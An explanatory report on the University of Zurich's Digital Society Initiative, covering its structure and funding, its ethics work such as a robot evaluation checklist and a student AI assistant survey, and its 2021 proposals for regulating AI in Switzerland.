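# The Digital Society Initiative of the University of Zurich and its work on AI ethics, law and governance

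## What is the Digital Society Initiative, and how does it work?

The Digital Society Initiative (DSI) is the University of Zurich's centre for research, teaching and public debate on digitalisation. All seven of the university's faculties support it, from law and medicine to theology and veterinary science, but it is not part of any of them. AI is one of its many subjects, which also include cybersecurity, computer games, libraries and urban mobility.

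Most people who work under the DSI's name hold posts in the faculties. The DSI gives them project money, rooms, shared courses and an office that helps with events and grant applications. When an audience member at the October 2024 general meeting asked how the DSI reacts to new EU laws, its director, Abraham Bernstein, answered that the DSI only provides infrastructure and that the content has to come from the researchers, according to the minutes (Digital Society Initiative, 2024). So a paper or newspaper column by a DSI member is primarily that member's own work. Partner bodies are also separate. The Center for Information Technology, Society, and Law, for instance, has a formal agreement with the DSI but is not part of it. The DSI takes positions as an institution mainly through its Strategy Lab, a yearly project with invited experts that began in 2021 with the regulation of AI.

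### Three founding dates

Starting in 2015, a working group of professors from all seven faculties developed the concept for the Digital Society Initiative (DSI), according to its latest biennial strategy document, the *DSI Roadmap 2026/27*. Bernstein and nine colleagues believed that the effects of digitalisation on society were not only a problem for computer scientists. At the DSI's anniversary event, Bernstein recalled that they had won over the then rector, Michael Hengartner, in a thirty-minute conversation, according to Inside IT's *Zürcher Digital Society Initiative feiert Jubiläum* (2026).

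The public launch followed on 14 September 2016, before more than 300 people. Johann Schneider-Ammann, who held the rotating Swiss presidency that year, praised the involvement of all the faculties, saying that theologians and sociologists mattered as much as computer scientists. Stöcklin reported from the event, in *This child is going to make us very proud*, that the founders had given themselves four years to start the first projects and find more money. They hoped for new professorships in the medium term.

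The DSI still had no bylaws and spent a pilot year on its rules and committees. The university formally founded it on 17 May 2017. The DSI names the University Executive Board, which runs the university, as the body that took this decision in its roadmap, but names the University Council, the supervisory body above the board, in its *History & Impact* timeline. The Executive Board more likely took the decision, because the German text of the roadmap also names it (*Universitätsleitung*) and because the DSI concluded its target agreement with the same board a year later.

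The DSI describes itself as founded in 2016, the year of its launch, and it celebrated its tenth birthday in 2026.

### Who decides what

The DSI's highest body is the Steering Committee, which consists of members of the university management and the deans of all seven faculties. It elects the Board of Directors and the Advisory Board and approves the annual budgets and reports, according to the DSI's *Board of Directors* page. The Board of Directors decides which research groups get DSI money and which outside grants the DSI will administer. Every faculty has had a seat on the board since two more members joined in November 2022.

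Six of the seven directors in October 2026 are:

- Noah Bubenhofer, arts and social sciences
- Jean-Michel Hatt, veterinary medicine
- Beth Singler, theology and the study of religion
- Sarah Summers, law
- Jan Dirk Wegner, science
- Claudia Witt, medicine

The remaining seat belongs to the Faculty of Business, Economics and Informatics. Bernstein almost certainly still holds it, being a computer scientist who has led the board since the launch and is listed as director in the DSI's report on its *General Meeting* (2025). The same report lists Markus Christen as managing director, a post Christen already held in 2016 and still held in August 2026 according to the DSI's profile of *Markus Christen*. The managing office supports the research groups, organises the teaching and handles contact with politicians, journalists and public authorities. Christen also leads a laboratory for digital ethics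 at the university's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, which is a research post and not a DSI office.

The DSI calls every board member a director or co-director, which causes some confusion. Wegner replaced the physicist Titus Neupert only in summer 2026, as the DSI announced in *Hello Jan, thanks Titus*, and some university pages still list Neupert. Many more still describe the law professor Florent Thouvenin as a director, though Thouvenin had left the board by spring 2025 at the latest. Law has one seat on the board, and a DSI news item from that spring, in the archive *2025* (2025), already introduces Summers as a director.

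The Advisory Board started in 2019 with ten prominent people from business, science, politics and the media. The DSI later announced that Doris Leuthard, a former member of the Swiss government, and the entrepreneur Thomas Dübendorfer had joined. Other bodies decide on budgets, appointments and grants, so the board can only advise.

Ordinary members also have a say through the general meeting, which elects new members every year and approves the roadmap with its list of research topics every second year. Members rate the topics in a survey beforehand, and the DSI removes those with very little support. AI topics appear throughout the list for 2026 and 2027, including fairness under ethics, liability and intellectual property under law, and the future of jobs under work.

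### How a community forms and gets money

Until 2020 any member of the network could ask the DSI for project funding, but since 2021 only DSI Communities can. These are self-organised groups of members from several disciplines who share a theme.

Founding a community requires a proposal to the Board of Directors and a programme with a budget for the coming year. According to the DSI's *Community Support* (2025), the programme must fit the roadmap. An approved community must apply again every year, and approval does not entitle it to funding. A new community can receive at most CHF 2,500, for basic meetings and exchange, and the board may grant it nothing.

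For the 2027 round, the DSI's *2026 Reporting & 2027 Program Proposal* requires each community to submit three things by 1 November 2026: a list of its members, a report on the past year that compares each goal with its outcome, and a plan and budget for the next year. The managing office evaluates these documents first. The directors then decide based on the past year's results, possible overlaps between communities and the money available, and the communities hear the decision by the end of November.

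A project must involve at least three members of the community, because the DSI does not want to pay for many small projects by individuals. It also does not fund hardware or product development. It favours plans that may lead to a larger outside grant. A community can request up to CHF 4,000 for coordination alone, down from 11,000, and gets a further 25 per cent on top of its activity costs. These amounts are small for research funding. They pay for workshops, visitors and the groundwork for grant applications, but a community that wants to run a sizeable study has to raise the money elsewhere.

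UZH.ai, a small central team that coordinates the university's AI activities, is now a second source of funding for community events on the use or criticism of AI. It makes its funding decisions without the DSI's board and puts its own brand on the events.

The DSI names thirteen communities in its leaflet *We shape the digital future* (2026). Two have AI in their titles: AI & Law, and AI, Culture & Society. The others are Health, Work, Education, Mobility, Ethics, Sustainability, Cybersecurity, Gaming, Libraries, Digital Publics and Digital Humanities. There were fourteen communities in 2025, before Communication and Democracy merged to form Digital Publics. The DSI announced the merger, the first of its kind, in its review of the year, *DSI 2025* (2025). The new community studies how platforms, algorithms and AI change public debate and collective decisions. Its website, *Digital Publics*,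 lists 107 members and eight projects. Researchers at any Swiss university can join once they belong to the DSI network.

### Fellows

Communities can also host guests, called DSI Fellows. The DSI appointed its first fellows from within the University of Zurich in spring 2018 and added an international programme that autumn. Today a fellow joins a community for a limited time and works on one of its projects. The community proposes the fellow in its annual application, with a short CV, and may request up to CHF 1,000 for travel and CHF 6,000 for living costs for a stay of at least two months, or proportionally less for a shorter one. In return, the fellow must write a paper, contribute to a workshop or make another substantial contribution to the community. Candidates shared by several communities get priority.

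María Vasquez Callo-Müller, a legal scholar, is with the AI & Law community from May to December 2026. The rules for digital trade are largely found in trade agreements, and she is asking whether they will still suffice as economies adapt to AI and governments come to treat trade as a matter of security. The DSI's *Fellows* page currently lists one other fellow, Matthew Wright, a cybersecurity professor at the Rochester Institute of Technology. His fellowship is for one keynote speech, on 12 November 2026, about tools that detect deepfakes. The speech draws on studies with 30 American intelligence analysts, 24 American journalists and 11 Bangladeshi journalists, who were found to need a single tool for video, sound and images.

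Fellows varied in how much work they did in Zurich, and some earlier ones did original research there. Linda Di Geronimo, a fellow from May to November 2019, studied "dark patterns", which are interfaces that trick users into doing something they did not intend. Di Geronimo's team recorded ten minutes of use of each of 240 popular apps, and two researchers checked every screen against an existing classification. According to the DSI's *Former Fellows*, 95 per cent of the apps contained at least one dark pattern.

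### Professors, postdocs and doctoral students

In 2018 the University Executive Board agreed to fund 18 new DSI Professorships, ten of them assistant professorships. The professors work in the faculties on subjects ranging from reinforcement learning and legal technology to digital religion. The DSI helps faculties position these posts, takes part in the selection, and shares the cost of five permanent positions.

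Published totals for DSI professorships range from 31 to 36 because they do not all count the same thing. The DSI's own process creates 31 professorships. By September 2025 the university had filled 27 of these and was still making appointments to the other four. There are also seven "associated" professorships, which the faculties created in the ordinary way and which deal with digitalisation. The DSI gives 34 as the number filled at the end of 2025, which very probably includes the associated posts, since 27 and seven make 34. The minutes of the October 2025 general meeting give a total of 32 "current" professorships (Digital Society Initiative, 2025). In November 2026 Inside IT reported 36 and said that all of them came out of the DSI. If that total also includes associated posts, Inside IT credited the DSI with several that the faculties set up themselves.

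DSI postdocs lead their own research groups, which is unusual at that stage of a career. According to the slides *Welcome to the DSI General Meeting 2023* (2023), a post could last up to four years and cost up to CHF 770,000. The programme produced eleven groups and one further post for "AI Buddy", a project to give students an AI assistant. One postdoc has since become a professor in Lausanne, and another, Felix Gille, went to the Federal Chancellery to work on a trustworthy data space for Switzerland.

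The Excellence Program is a two-year course that doctoral students take on top of the ordinary doctorate. It has run since 2020 and had admitted 94 people by the end of 2025, of whom 35 held scholarships. The scholarships ended with the 2025 intake. UZH.ai has partly replaced them with a "UZH.ai Fellowship", which is unrelated to the visiting fellows described above. It contributes CHF 47,000 to the first-year salary of a doctoral student who works on AI, whether the research is technical, legal or ethical, as the DSI explained in *New* (2026).

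The network has grown every year. It had 90 members at the end of 2016, about 500 in 2021 and more than 1,100 in November 2023. The DSI reported around 1,400 in September 2025 and 1,431 that October, after the general meeting had elected 103 full and 132 associate members in one vote. Inside IT put the number at about 1,600 in November 2026. More than 300 of the members are professors at the University of Zurich, and many others come from different institutions. Membership requires registration and a vote but no job or grant, so the total is a much better measure of the network's reach than of the amount of work done in it.

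### Who pays, and what happens after 2029

The university funds part of the DSI under a target agreement with the Executive Board, last updated in May 2021. Much of the rest comes from DIZH, the digitalisation initiative of the Zurich higher education institutions, which started in 2020 and links the university with the canton's other public higher education institutions. Silvia Steiner, the canton's education director, said at the DSI's anniversary that the DSI had inspired her to found DIZH.

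DIZH funds the postdoc groups and the "Infrastructures & Labs", shared research facilities that could receive up to CHF 200,000 each for one or two years. At the end of 2025, ten of the facilities were running and eleven had finished. Researchers compete for this funding. DIZH is much larger than its DSI share, with over 100 projects in its innovation programme by July 2025, according to DIZH's *Plenary assembly 2025* (2025). A private foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, supports the DSI's digital courses for members of parliament.

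The DSI's existence is guaranteed only until DIZH ends in 2029. Bernstein told the 2024 general meeting that anything was possible, from letting the DSI expire to creating a new centre. The Steering Committee had by then commissioned a report on the options, *The Future of the DSI*, which it received in May 2025. The university plans to settle the main points in 2026 and 2027. The DSI will not make that decision, but it can supply further ideas if the Executive Board asks. The university management is still discussing how UZH.ai and AI Buddy, which the DSI has supported since 2024, should relate to whatever comes next.

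Some of the shrinking has already begun. The last postdocs and scholarship holders started in 2025, and Bernstein (2024), in *Welcome to the DSI General Meeting 2024*, gave 2026 as the end of the call for labs. If the DSI continued after 2029, it would need new money for postdocs, scholarships and labs, or would have to rely mainly on its communities, courses and professorships.

### How a Swiss federal law is made

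People who want to shape AI law in Switzerland, at the DSI or elsewhere, can do so at several stages of a slow procedure. The Federal Council, the seven-member national government, usually prepares the bill, often because parliament has instructed it to. A government department writes a preliminary draft. The Federal Council then opens a consultation, usually for at least three months, in which the cantons, political parties, interest groups and anyone else, including university researchers, can comment. The government revises the draft in response, or sometimes drops it, and sends the bill to parliament with an explanatory report. The two chambers, the National Council and the Council of States, debate it in turn and must agree on identical wording. After the final vote, opponents have 100 days from official publication to collect 50,000 signatures. If they succeed, or if eight cantons demand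 it, the law goes to a referendum, which is decided by a simple majority of those voting. A change to the constitution always goes to a popular vote and needs a majority of both voters and cantons.

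## What has the DSI contributed to the ethics of AI?

Ethics is one of thirteen headings in the research agenda for 2026 and 2027, which forms the appendix to the DSI's roadmap. It has six themes:

- big data and surveillance
- fairness in AI and algorithms
- manipulation in the digital realm, for instance through affective computing, meaning technology that detects or influences emotions
- the role of ethics guidelines and their relation to the law
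- trust in and control of algorithmic and autonomous systems
- value-sensitive innovation, which means considering people's values while a technology is still in development

Members' suggestions produced 41 topic areas for the DSI's agenda in 2019 and another 21 in 2021. The list was growing so fast that the DSI introduced a members' survey in 2023. After the survey, the communities help to regroup and refine the topics. The final list is in alphabetical order, not order of importance.

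The DSI's list does not refer to catastrophic risk from advanced AI, such as people losing control of very capable systems. A researcher could study this risk under the item on trust and control, and the DSI calls the list neither exhaustive nor exclusive.

### A checklist for robots

The DSI's first public topic was the control of autonomous machines. According to its *History & Impact* timeline, 200 people attended its 2017 event on digitalisation in the military, alternatively titled "How NOT to build a Terminator". Its first white paper, *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2017), followed that November. It sets out a procedure for officials who buy robots for armies, police forces and disaster services.

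The DSI published the paper, but a team under Markus Christen at the university's Center for Ethics did the research, with outside specialists in law, philosophy and military ethics. They interviewed 21 further experts and held a two-day workshop in Zurich. The technology centre of the Swiss defence ministry, armasuisse Science + Technology, paid for the research.

The procedure has three steps. First, the evaluator checks whether the machine is an autonomous robot, which means it can sense, compute, act physically on its surroundings and communicate, at least in a rudimentary way. The evaluator then rates it low, medium or high on five dimensions of autonomy: energy supply, independence from human control, interaction with the environment, learning and mobility. The procedure covers any robot rated high on at least one dimension and excludes those rated low on all five. Cases in between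 are a matter of judgement. An ordinary landmine is excluded because it only reacts to contact and a person decides where to put it. Christen and colleagues add that a machine outside the procedure can still raise serious ethical problems.

Second, the evaluator asks whether the robot's designers or users intend it to do harm. There are four questions:

- Does it carry a gun, explosives or a similar weapon, or could someone easily fit one?
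- Can it damage people's senses or nervous system, for example with a blinding laser?
- Is it meant to terrify people?
- Does it have any other destructive device, such as a microwave weapon?

A robot belongs in the harmless category only if all four answers are a clear "no." If any answer is unclear, the evaluator must treat the robot like a weapon.

Third, the evaluator rates every robot on 29 criteria. Robots meant to harm are rated on eight more, which cover matters such as targeting and whether the robot's use can be limited to a particular place and time. For predictability, the evaluator asks whether the robot behaves as expected within its intended use, and gives the criterion more weight the more the robot relies on machine learning. A robot gets green if it has never behaved unexpectedly, amber if it has done so rarely and engineers could explain why afterwards, and red if its behaviour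 is hard to predict or explain. Grey means that the criterion does not apply.

Christen and colleagues set no number of red ratings at which a purchase must stop. The more amber and red ratings there are, the better the buyer's justification must be, but they do not say what would be good enough. Their ratings do not replace the legal review of new weapons required by an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

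Some of the ratings are odd. A robot designed to kill, whose owner will use it that way, can get amber for lethality if tests show that it almost never kills anyone by accident, but a lethal robot whose owner intends to use it without killing gets red. The criterion seems to measure whether a robot's use matches its design at least as much as how dangerous the robot is.

### The checklist applied to one robot

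In *The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice*, Trusilo and Burri (2021) report trying the procedure on four prototype robots at a rescue training site in July 2020. Both worked at the University of St. Gallen, not the DSI, although Burri had helped write the white paper. They watched each robot operate and then interviewed its team leader. All 37 criteria applied to one robot, a drone that fires a net at other drones, and 29 applied to the other three, which included a 13-tonne excavator.

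Their main example is ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The version they assessed belonged to a team that later won an underground search competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

ANYmal easily passed the first step. It could explore unknown terrain without human input for about an hour before it had to recharge. It adapted to experience during training, though not during operation. At the second step, the answer to all four questions about harm was no. The third step turned up several problems:

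- **Appearance:** The team had not considered how the robot looked. This hardly matters in a competition, but it could matter a great deal to someone trapped under rubble who has never seen a robot.
- **Cybersecurity:** The robot's wireless link was open to hacking because the team had not encrypted it, considering the threat low.
- **Emergent properties:** ANYmal shared data with other walking and flying robots, and such groups can behave in ways that nobody planned.
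- **Dual use:** The team had not addressed it, but weapons would not have been easy to fit. The rating was amber, with medium weight.
- **Misuse:** Nothing in the design prevented an army from using ANYmal to look for enemy fighters instead of disaster victims. The rating was red, also with medium weight.

A rescue service could still buy ANYmal after this assessment, but it would have to explain how it planned to deal with these points.

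Trusilo and Burri concluded that the conversations were more valuable than the colours. The developers they met knew little about the policy debate, had not thought much about military uses, and expected governments to decide what was lawful. The conversations plausibly helped, but Burri was assessing a tool he had helped to create, and the study reports no design changes as a result.

The exercise also exposed weaknesses in the procedure. All four robots could do harm if someone misused them, so it may make sense to apply all 37 criteria every time. The weights do not properly reflect how likely a problem is. The procedure also works only for physical robots and not for chatbots and software agents, which are the kinds of AI most people now use.

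### A checklist for researchers

Christen was also jointly responsible for the Data Protection and Ethics Self-Assessment Tool (DESAT), a questionnaire for the university's researchers whose work involves people or their data, whether or not it uses AI. In *A Solid Basis for Research*, Huber gives the example of a sociologist who wants to collect refugees' messages automatically from a Telegram channel but does not know whether this is legal or whether the refugees must be told.

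The first block of multiple-choice questions covers data protection: who collects and stores the data, who else receives them, whether they include sensitive details such as religion, and whether cantonal or EU law applies. The second block covers ethics and establishes whether the project falls under the Human Research Act and so has to go to the cantonal ethics committee, or whether the researcher should contact a faculty committee, for example because vulnerable people are taking part. The researcher then receives a report with open questions and next steps, and can also use the report to support a grant application or a publication.

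Before DESAT, researchers had to describe their plans in detail to the legal office or an ethics committee, whose staff reviewed each case. Now only complex cases should need that review.

The university built DESAT into its standard process for outside grants in April 2023 and held a launch event that September. The step is optional, however, and neither Huber nor the DSI's roadmap two years later gives figures on its use. It is therefore unknown whether DESAT has prevented any breaches or reduced the committees' work.

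### The Digital Ethics Lab and the communities

The DSI founded the Digital Ethics Lab in 2019 to study ethical issues in cybersecurity, big data and AI. This is almost certainly the lab that Christen now leads outside the DSI, so its publications are best credited to its own researchers rather than to the DSI.

The DSI's Ethics community organised an AI Week in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had become widely known. The DSI cites the large attendance as a sign of public interest in AI. The AI, Culture & Society community has a reading group.

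### Digital twins in medicine

The DSI's more concrete recommendations have come from its Strategy Labs. The first lab was on AI law, and the second, in 2022, was on how medicine could use AI responsibly. Twenty scientists from five faculties and three university hospitals met for the second lab's first workshop that June. The group wrote four case studies, set from the present to the distant future, in which the AI makes progressively more decisions on its own. It then concentrated on one technology, the digital twin.

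A digital twin combines a person's own data, such as heart rate and blood pressure, with models of the body based on data from many other people. A doctor could try a cancer drug on the twin before giving it to the patient. The owner might also learn from the twin that lunch contained too little fibre.

The lab's position paper, by Biller-Andorno, Christen and colleagues (2023), addresses patients, health professionals, manufacturers, and regulators and insurers separately. Gull describes its main recommendations in *Our Digital Doppelgangers*, a report for the university's magazine. People should decide how their own digital twin is designed and what happens to their data. This needs legislation because private companies will probably build most twins. Companies should also share anonymised health data with one another, because good models need a lot of data. Healthcare must remain available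 to people who refuse a twin.

Gull raises a difficulty with the last point. Doctors would have less up-to-date information about patients without a twin, and it would be harder to collect, so these patients would get less effective care. They would keep the right to refuse a twin, but refusing would harm their health. Gull also expects lobbying over data sharing, because companies would have to give up something valuable.

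In summer 2023 the DSI and the polling firm GFS Bern surveyed a representative sample of the Swiss population about digital twins in medicine. Iqbal, Krauthammer and colleagues (2025) used the results to validate the recommendations in *A consensus statement on the use of digital twins in medicine*. They report that 62 per cent of respondents were interested in digital twins, 87 per cent opposed making them compulsory, and 75 per cent thought the state was responsible for the necessary infrastructure. The results are strong evidence of public support for a right to refuse, but weaker evidence of demand, because few respondents can have had any experience of a digital twin. They also cannot show whether the recommendations would work.

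### AI at the university

The 2023 lab was about education, research and innovation. About 20 experts met for three days in August on the Weissenstein, a mountain near Solothurn. Martinez Moreno, Schawinski and colleagues wrote the resulting position paper. Their group included people from the university, the cantonal administration, Google and an AI company.

The DSI's *AI in Education, Research, and Innovation* starts from the premise that AI could already write texts that were hard to tell from a person's, so universities could not go on teaching as before. If students can get information and finished text from a machine, the time they spend with teachers and each other should go to things a machine does less well. The paper therefore expects discussion and reflection to become more important in teaching. In a commentary on behalf of all the authors, Bernstein added that students must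 still learn to write and think critically, and that universities should develop their own AI tools.

The University of Zurich acted on the last recommendation with AI Buddy, its assistant for students. Doctoral students in the DSI's Excellence Program designed a survey to find out what students wanted, and it was sent through the university's mailing lists in April 2024. Martínez Moreno, Christen and Bernstein (2026) analysed the answers in *Towards an AI Buddy for every University Student*. Of the 1,310 responses, they discarded those that were incomplete or had taken under five minutes. The remaining 926 came from all seven faculties and made up about 3 per cent of the student body.

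Of the participants, 97 per cent had already used AI. Their average willingness to use an AI Buddy was 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Women rated their own digital competence lower than men rated theirs (3.9 against 4.7 out of 7) but were just as willing to use the AI Buddy.

The students most often mentioned time as a benefit and overwhelmingly mentioned data protection as a concern. Four in five would share their timetable with the assistant, but only about half would share their academic records and 9 per cent their trace data. While 69 per cent would let the development team see their data, only 23 per cent would let university officials use it for assessment. Only 27 per cent believed that users would have an advantage over other students, but 58 per cent would feel compelled to use the assistant if others were gaining an advantage.

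Martínez Moreno and colleagues also examined whether an AI assistant might keep students away from campus. They compared students' willingness to use it with ten reasons for coming to the university and found two statistically significant links. Students who were more willing to use the assistant were slightly less motivated to attend lectures (a correlation of −0.08) and to use library books (−0.11). The researchers suggest that the assistant may partly replace these activities, but the evidence is thin. Each link accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation between students, and the one for lectures would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing ten reasons at once. The assistant also did not yet exist, so the survey could measure only intentions.

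The chatbot AI Buddy went live in September 2025 for the Faculty of Business, Economics and Informatics. Since September 2026 it has been open to all students and staff under the name askUZH, according to the University of Zurich's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. It answers questions about libraries, courses, IT and other central services. For three faculties (business, theology and veterinary medicine), it also answers questions about study regulations and deadlines.

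askUZH does much less than the companion in the survey. The students were most interested in help with proofreading, managing references and academic advice, and askUZH so far covers only some of the academic advice. A teaching assistant that can answer questions about a particular course's material is still in development. It will run on the university's own infrastructure, partly because students already upload lecture material to outside services, where the university has little control over it. It would also be free, which matters to students who cannot afford a subscription.

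The university has followed the survey more closely on privacy. It promises in *About the Project* to explain how askUZH uses data and to let users decide how much they share. The project began as a DSI idea and is now part of the university's wider digital strategy, though several DSI directors have helped to oversee it. The university lets students vote on new features, and in April and May 2026 it ran another survey on AI in their studies. It has not said in its public descriptions how many people use askUZH, how often its answers are right or whether it saves time.

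### Disinformation

Through its fourth lab, in 2024, the DSI wanted to contribute to the consultation on a draft law on communication platforms. The Federal Council had ordered the draft, which was modelled on the EU's Digital Services Act and would give users more rights and require more transparency from the platforms. It was unclear how far the law would deal with disinformation, and the DSI wanted to draw attention to this gap, as it explained in *Disinformation*. A linguist, a communication scientist and Christen, as the ethicist, formed the scientific committee.

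The lab led to a month of public events that autumn and a workshop for journalists, where the media researcher Daniel Vogler spoke about deepfakes, social bots and alternative media in Switzerland. In its roadmap, the DSI lists disinformation among the topics on which it has published a position paper, but its page on the lab covers only the aim, the people involved and the events, with no position paper or recommendations.

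## What law for AI did the DSI propose for Switzerland?

In 2021 the DSI advised Switzerland to regulate AI by amending existing laws, and adding new ones where these left gaps, rather than by passing a general law on AI. The advice came from the DSI's first Strategy Lab, but its main idea had appeared in a study a year earlier.

### The study for TA-SWISS

TA-SWISS, the Swiss foundation for technology assessment, commissioned the study to inform policy on AI systems that make or support decisions about people. Markus Christen led it with Clemens Mader of Empa, a Swiss federal research institute, and Johann Čas of the Austrian Academy of Sciences. *Wenn Algorithmen für uns entscheiden* ("When Algorithms Decide for Us"; Christen, Mader and colleagues, 2020) examines five fields: work; education and research; consumption; the media; and public administration and the courts. It leaves out speculation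 about superintelligent AI.

For each field, the team reviewed the research and the measures under discussion internationally. They then asked more than 300 experts, in two rounds, to assess uses of AI, their opportunities and risks, and possible measures. After two workshops on the results, the team made seven general recommendations and two for each field. The survey shows only what experts expected to work, since it did not test any of the measures.

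Five of the general recommendations concern regulation:

- Parliament should solve specific problems field by field, with technology-neutral rules, instead of passing a general "AI law". It should review the need for new rules regularly and take EU developments into account.
- Lawmakers should not treat AI as a data protection problem. Discrimination, and risks from data that are not about people, need other solutions.
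- Courts, police and other authorities should meet stricter requirements than private users of AI.
- Companies should disclose when they use AI for decisions that significantly affect people. They should give more information on request, including to civil society organisations, but not at the expense of trade secrets.
- Private certification of AI is welcome, but AI systems should not generally need approval before they go on the market.

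The other two call for AI specialists to learn about law and ethics, and for more public debate and research on risks. The recommendations for specific fields include giving employees a say when their company uses AI to monitor them.

### Who wrote the position paper

The Strategy Lab discussed regulation at a workshop in Balsthal, in the canton of Solothurn, from 26 to 28 August 2021. The workshop led to the Digital Society Initiative's *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which appeared that November and has sixteen authors. Four of them had also worked on the TA-SWISS study: Christen, Abraham Bernstein, the Zurich law professor Florent Thouvenin and the Basel law professor Nadja Braun Binder. The two texts therefore do not independently support the conclusion they share.

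Most authors were academics, but Anna Mätzener and Matthias Spielkamp represented AlgorithmWatch Switzerland, an organisation that investigates automated decisions and campaigns for rules on them. Three federal officials took part in the workshop but were not authors: Monique Cossali Sauvain from the Federal Office of Justice, Roger Dubach from the foreign ministry and Thomas Schneider from the communications office. All three represented Switzerland on the Council of Europe committee that was studying a possible legal framework for AI. Despite their participation, the paper is not a statement of government policy.

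More than 120 people followed the presentation on 10 November, on site or online, according to the Digital Society Initiative's *Broad interest in the regulation of AI*.

The group wrote about "algorithmic systems" rather than AI. The term covers any technology with the same effects on people, so a company could not avoid a rule by using simpler software. The group gave equal weight to the goals of leaving as much room as possible for useful systems and protecting individuals and society from harm.

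### Why no general AI act?

The case against a general AI act is that most of the harms also occur without AI, the technology changes too fast for a law tied to it, and existing law already covers many of the issues.

The premise that the harms are not unique to AI is strongest for discrimination. A loan officer can also reject a customer because of her origin, and a law that covered only machines would not help that customer. The premise is weaker where the harm depends on scale. The group acknowledged that algorithmic systems can influence people much more precisely and in much greater numbers. Thouvenin and Volz (2024), in *Diskriminierung*, later added that a biased system can discriminate against many people, and that its results can make the bias worse if they become training data. Even the developers often find this hard to detect. Harms that existed before AI may therefore need new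 forms of prevention, although Thouvenin and Volz also point out that correcting a system is much easier than changing a society's prejudices.

Events since 2021 support the premise about fast change. ChatGPT appeared a year after the position paper, and AI-generated text and images soon became a central subject of regulation. But the premise only counts against laws tied to a particular technology. A general act can instead sort systems by what people use them for, such as credit checks or policing, and these uses change more slowly. Amending several laws is also slow, because each amendment has to go through the Swiss legislative process.

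Existing law already covers a good deal. Data protection law applies whenever a system processes personal data, the owners of vehicles and drones are liable without fault, and medical devices need approval. But the group found gaps in the law on transparency, discrimination, manipulation and liability. The communications office, BAKOM, has since published a review by the Federal Office of Justice, *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen*. The review confirms that Swiss law already contains rules that apply to AI, but finds that additions seem necessary to make systems more transparent, assess their effects on fundamental rights and ensure control.

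The three premises make a good case against a law on AI as a technology, but they do not show that Switzerland needs little new law. The group itself proposed a general equal treatment act, which would be a major change, and wanted the government to examine whether the country also needed a general law on IT security.

### Labels, explanations and a public register

The group proposed a duty to label algorithmic systems so that people who interact with them can recognise that they are not dealing with a human. It suggested putting this duty in the Data Protection Act, since these interactions usually involve personal data.

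People whom a decision significantly affects must also be able to understand it. They should learn, in language a layperson can follow, which data the system used, which criteria mattered and how to challenge the result. They do not need to know how the system works technically. The more important the decision, the fuller the explanation should be.

The group suggested a public register of the areas in which authorities use algorithmic systems. It would list the type and origin of the data, the legal basis, the purpose, the logic of the system, the responsible body and the developers. Journalists and civil society organisations could then look for problems without waiting for someone to complain.

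### Manipulation

The group treated voters and consumers separately. For voters, it worried about targeted messages that only a few people see, because the wider public has no chance to refute them. But it was reluctant to restrict speech. It wanted platforms to disclose the criteria they use to show, suppress or flag content, and to leave judgement of the content itself to public debate.

Unfair competition law already covers false and misleading information given to consumers. The group was less sure what to do about platforms that show an endless supply of new content to keep people watching advertisements. It recommended examining whether this needs regulation, especially to protect minors.

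The law might not have to forbid manipulation if people could reverse its effects. Consumers could be given a right to withdraw from a purchase, as they already can with door-to-door and telephone sales. Voters can already challenge the result of a vote that false information has significantly influenced. Reversal would work for a purchase, but it would not help a teenager who has spent months scrolling.

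### Liability, safety and approval

Under Switzerland's general liability rules, a person who suffers damage outside a contract has to prove that someone was at fault. This is difficult when an algorithmic system caused the damage. Strict liability would remove the problem, because the system's operator would have to pay even without fault.

The group nevertheless rejected strict liability for all operators. It wanted lawmakers to decide sector by sector, as they have for vehicles and drones. The only reason the paper gives is that lawmakers could then coordinate liability with the safety rules operators already have to follow. This makes sense for sectors with detailed safety rules, but in sectors without them, victims would still have to prove fault.

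Manufacturers would take on more responsibility. The Product Liability Act was written for physical objects that leave the manufacturer's control once sold. The group wanted it to cover algorithmic systems too, including their later development. A manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that someone else had improperly interfered with the system.

Safety requirements should depend on how a system is used, so one that controls the power supply would have to meet stricter requirements than a robot vacuum cleaner. They should also cover newer attacks, such as tampering with training data. Data protection law requires security only for personal data, and a system that runs a power grid may not process any. The group therefore suggested either examining a general IT security law or making technical standards binding.

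Some products, such as vehicles and medical devices, already need approval. Under the proposal, the authorities would review that approval when a system has changed significantly, including through its own learning. The group also wanted to examine new approval procedures for care robots, cleaning robots and toys, and possibly for software that predicts crime. Certification might be enough for less risky products. This part of the proposal is close to a risk-based approach, although the proposal would not put the rules into one act.

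### Bans and EU rules

The group asked the authorities to examine a ban or moratorium on two uses of AI, to give Switzerland time to study the consequences. The first was facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public spaces, where it could lead to mass surveillance. The second was social scoring, which means rating people, to decide who gets basic resources such as state services, credit or social security. AlgorithmWatch Switzerland, the group's co-author organisation, took a stronger position in its *Position Paper*, writing that there "seems to be no alternative" to bans or moratoria for some uses.

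The group also opposed copying all of the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal at the time. Swiss companies that wanted to sell in the EU would have to follow the Act anyway, so copying it would mainly burden companies that did not sell there. The group wanted to give these companies more freedom, for example through a general ban on discrimination instead of detailed requirements for risk management and data quality. It still expected Switzerland to adopt some aspects of EU law and to take an active part in the European debate. The argument about the burden on these companies is reasonable, but detailed requirements would also protect their Swiss customers.

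### A bank refuses a loan

Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan. According to TA-SWISS's *Kopflos klug* (2020), the short version of the study, such software analyses other customers' personal details and finances, and whether they paid on time. It uses these data to build a model that predicts how likely a new customer is to repay.

Under the position paper's rules, the woman could find out that a system had made the decision and why. She might learn, for example, that her years of part-time work had counted against her. The bank would not have to explain the technical details.

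The explanation alone would not give her a claim. Swiss law mostly prohibits discrimination by the state, not by private companies, so the group proposed a general equal treatment act. Under such an act, she could take action if the bank had treated her worse because of a protected characteristic, such as her gender, without an objective reason.

She would normally have to prove this, and would lose if the evidence was unclear. The group suggested reversing the burden of proof. She would then only need enough evidence to make discrimination plausible, perhaps that the bank had lent to men with similar incomes and debts. The bank would have to prove that its decision was not based on her gender. The group thought companies could often do this, because it is generally possible to identify the criteria a system has used. That seems optimistic for complex self-learning systems, which Thouvenin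 and Volz say can be a black box.

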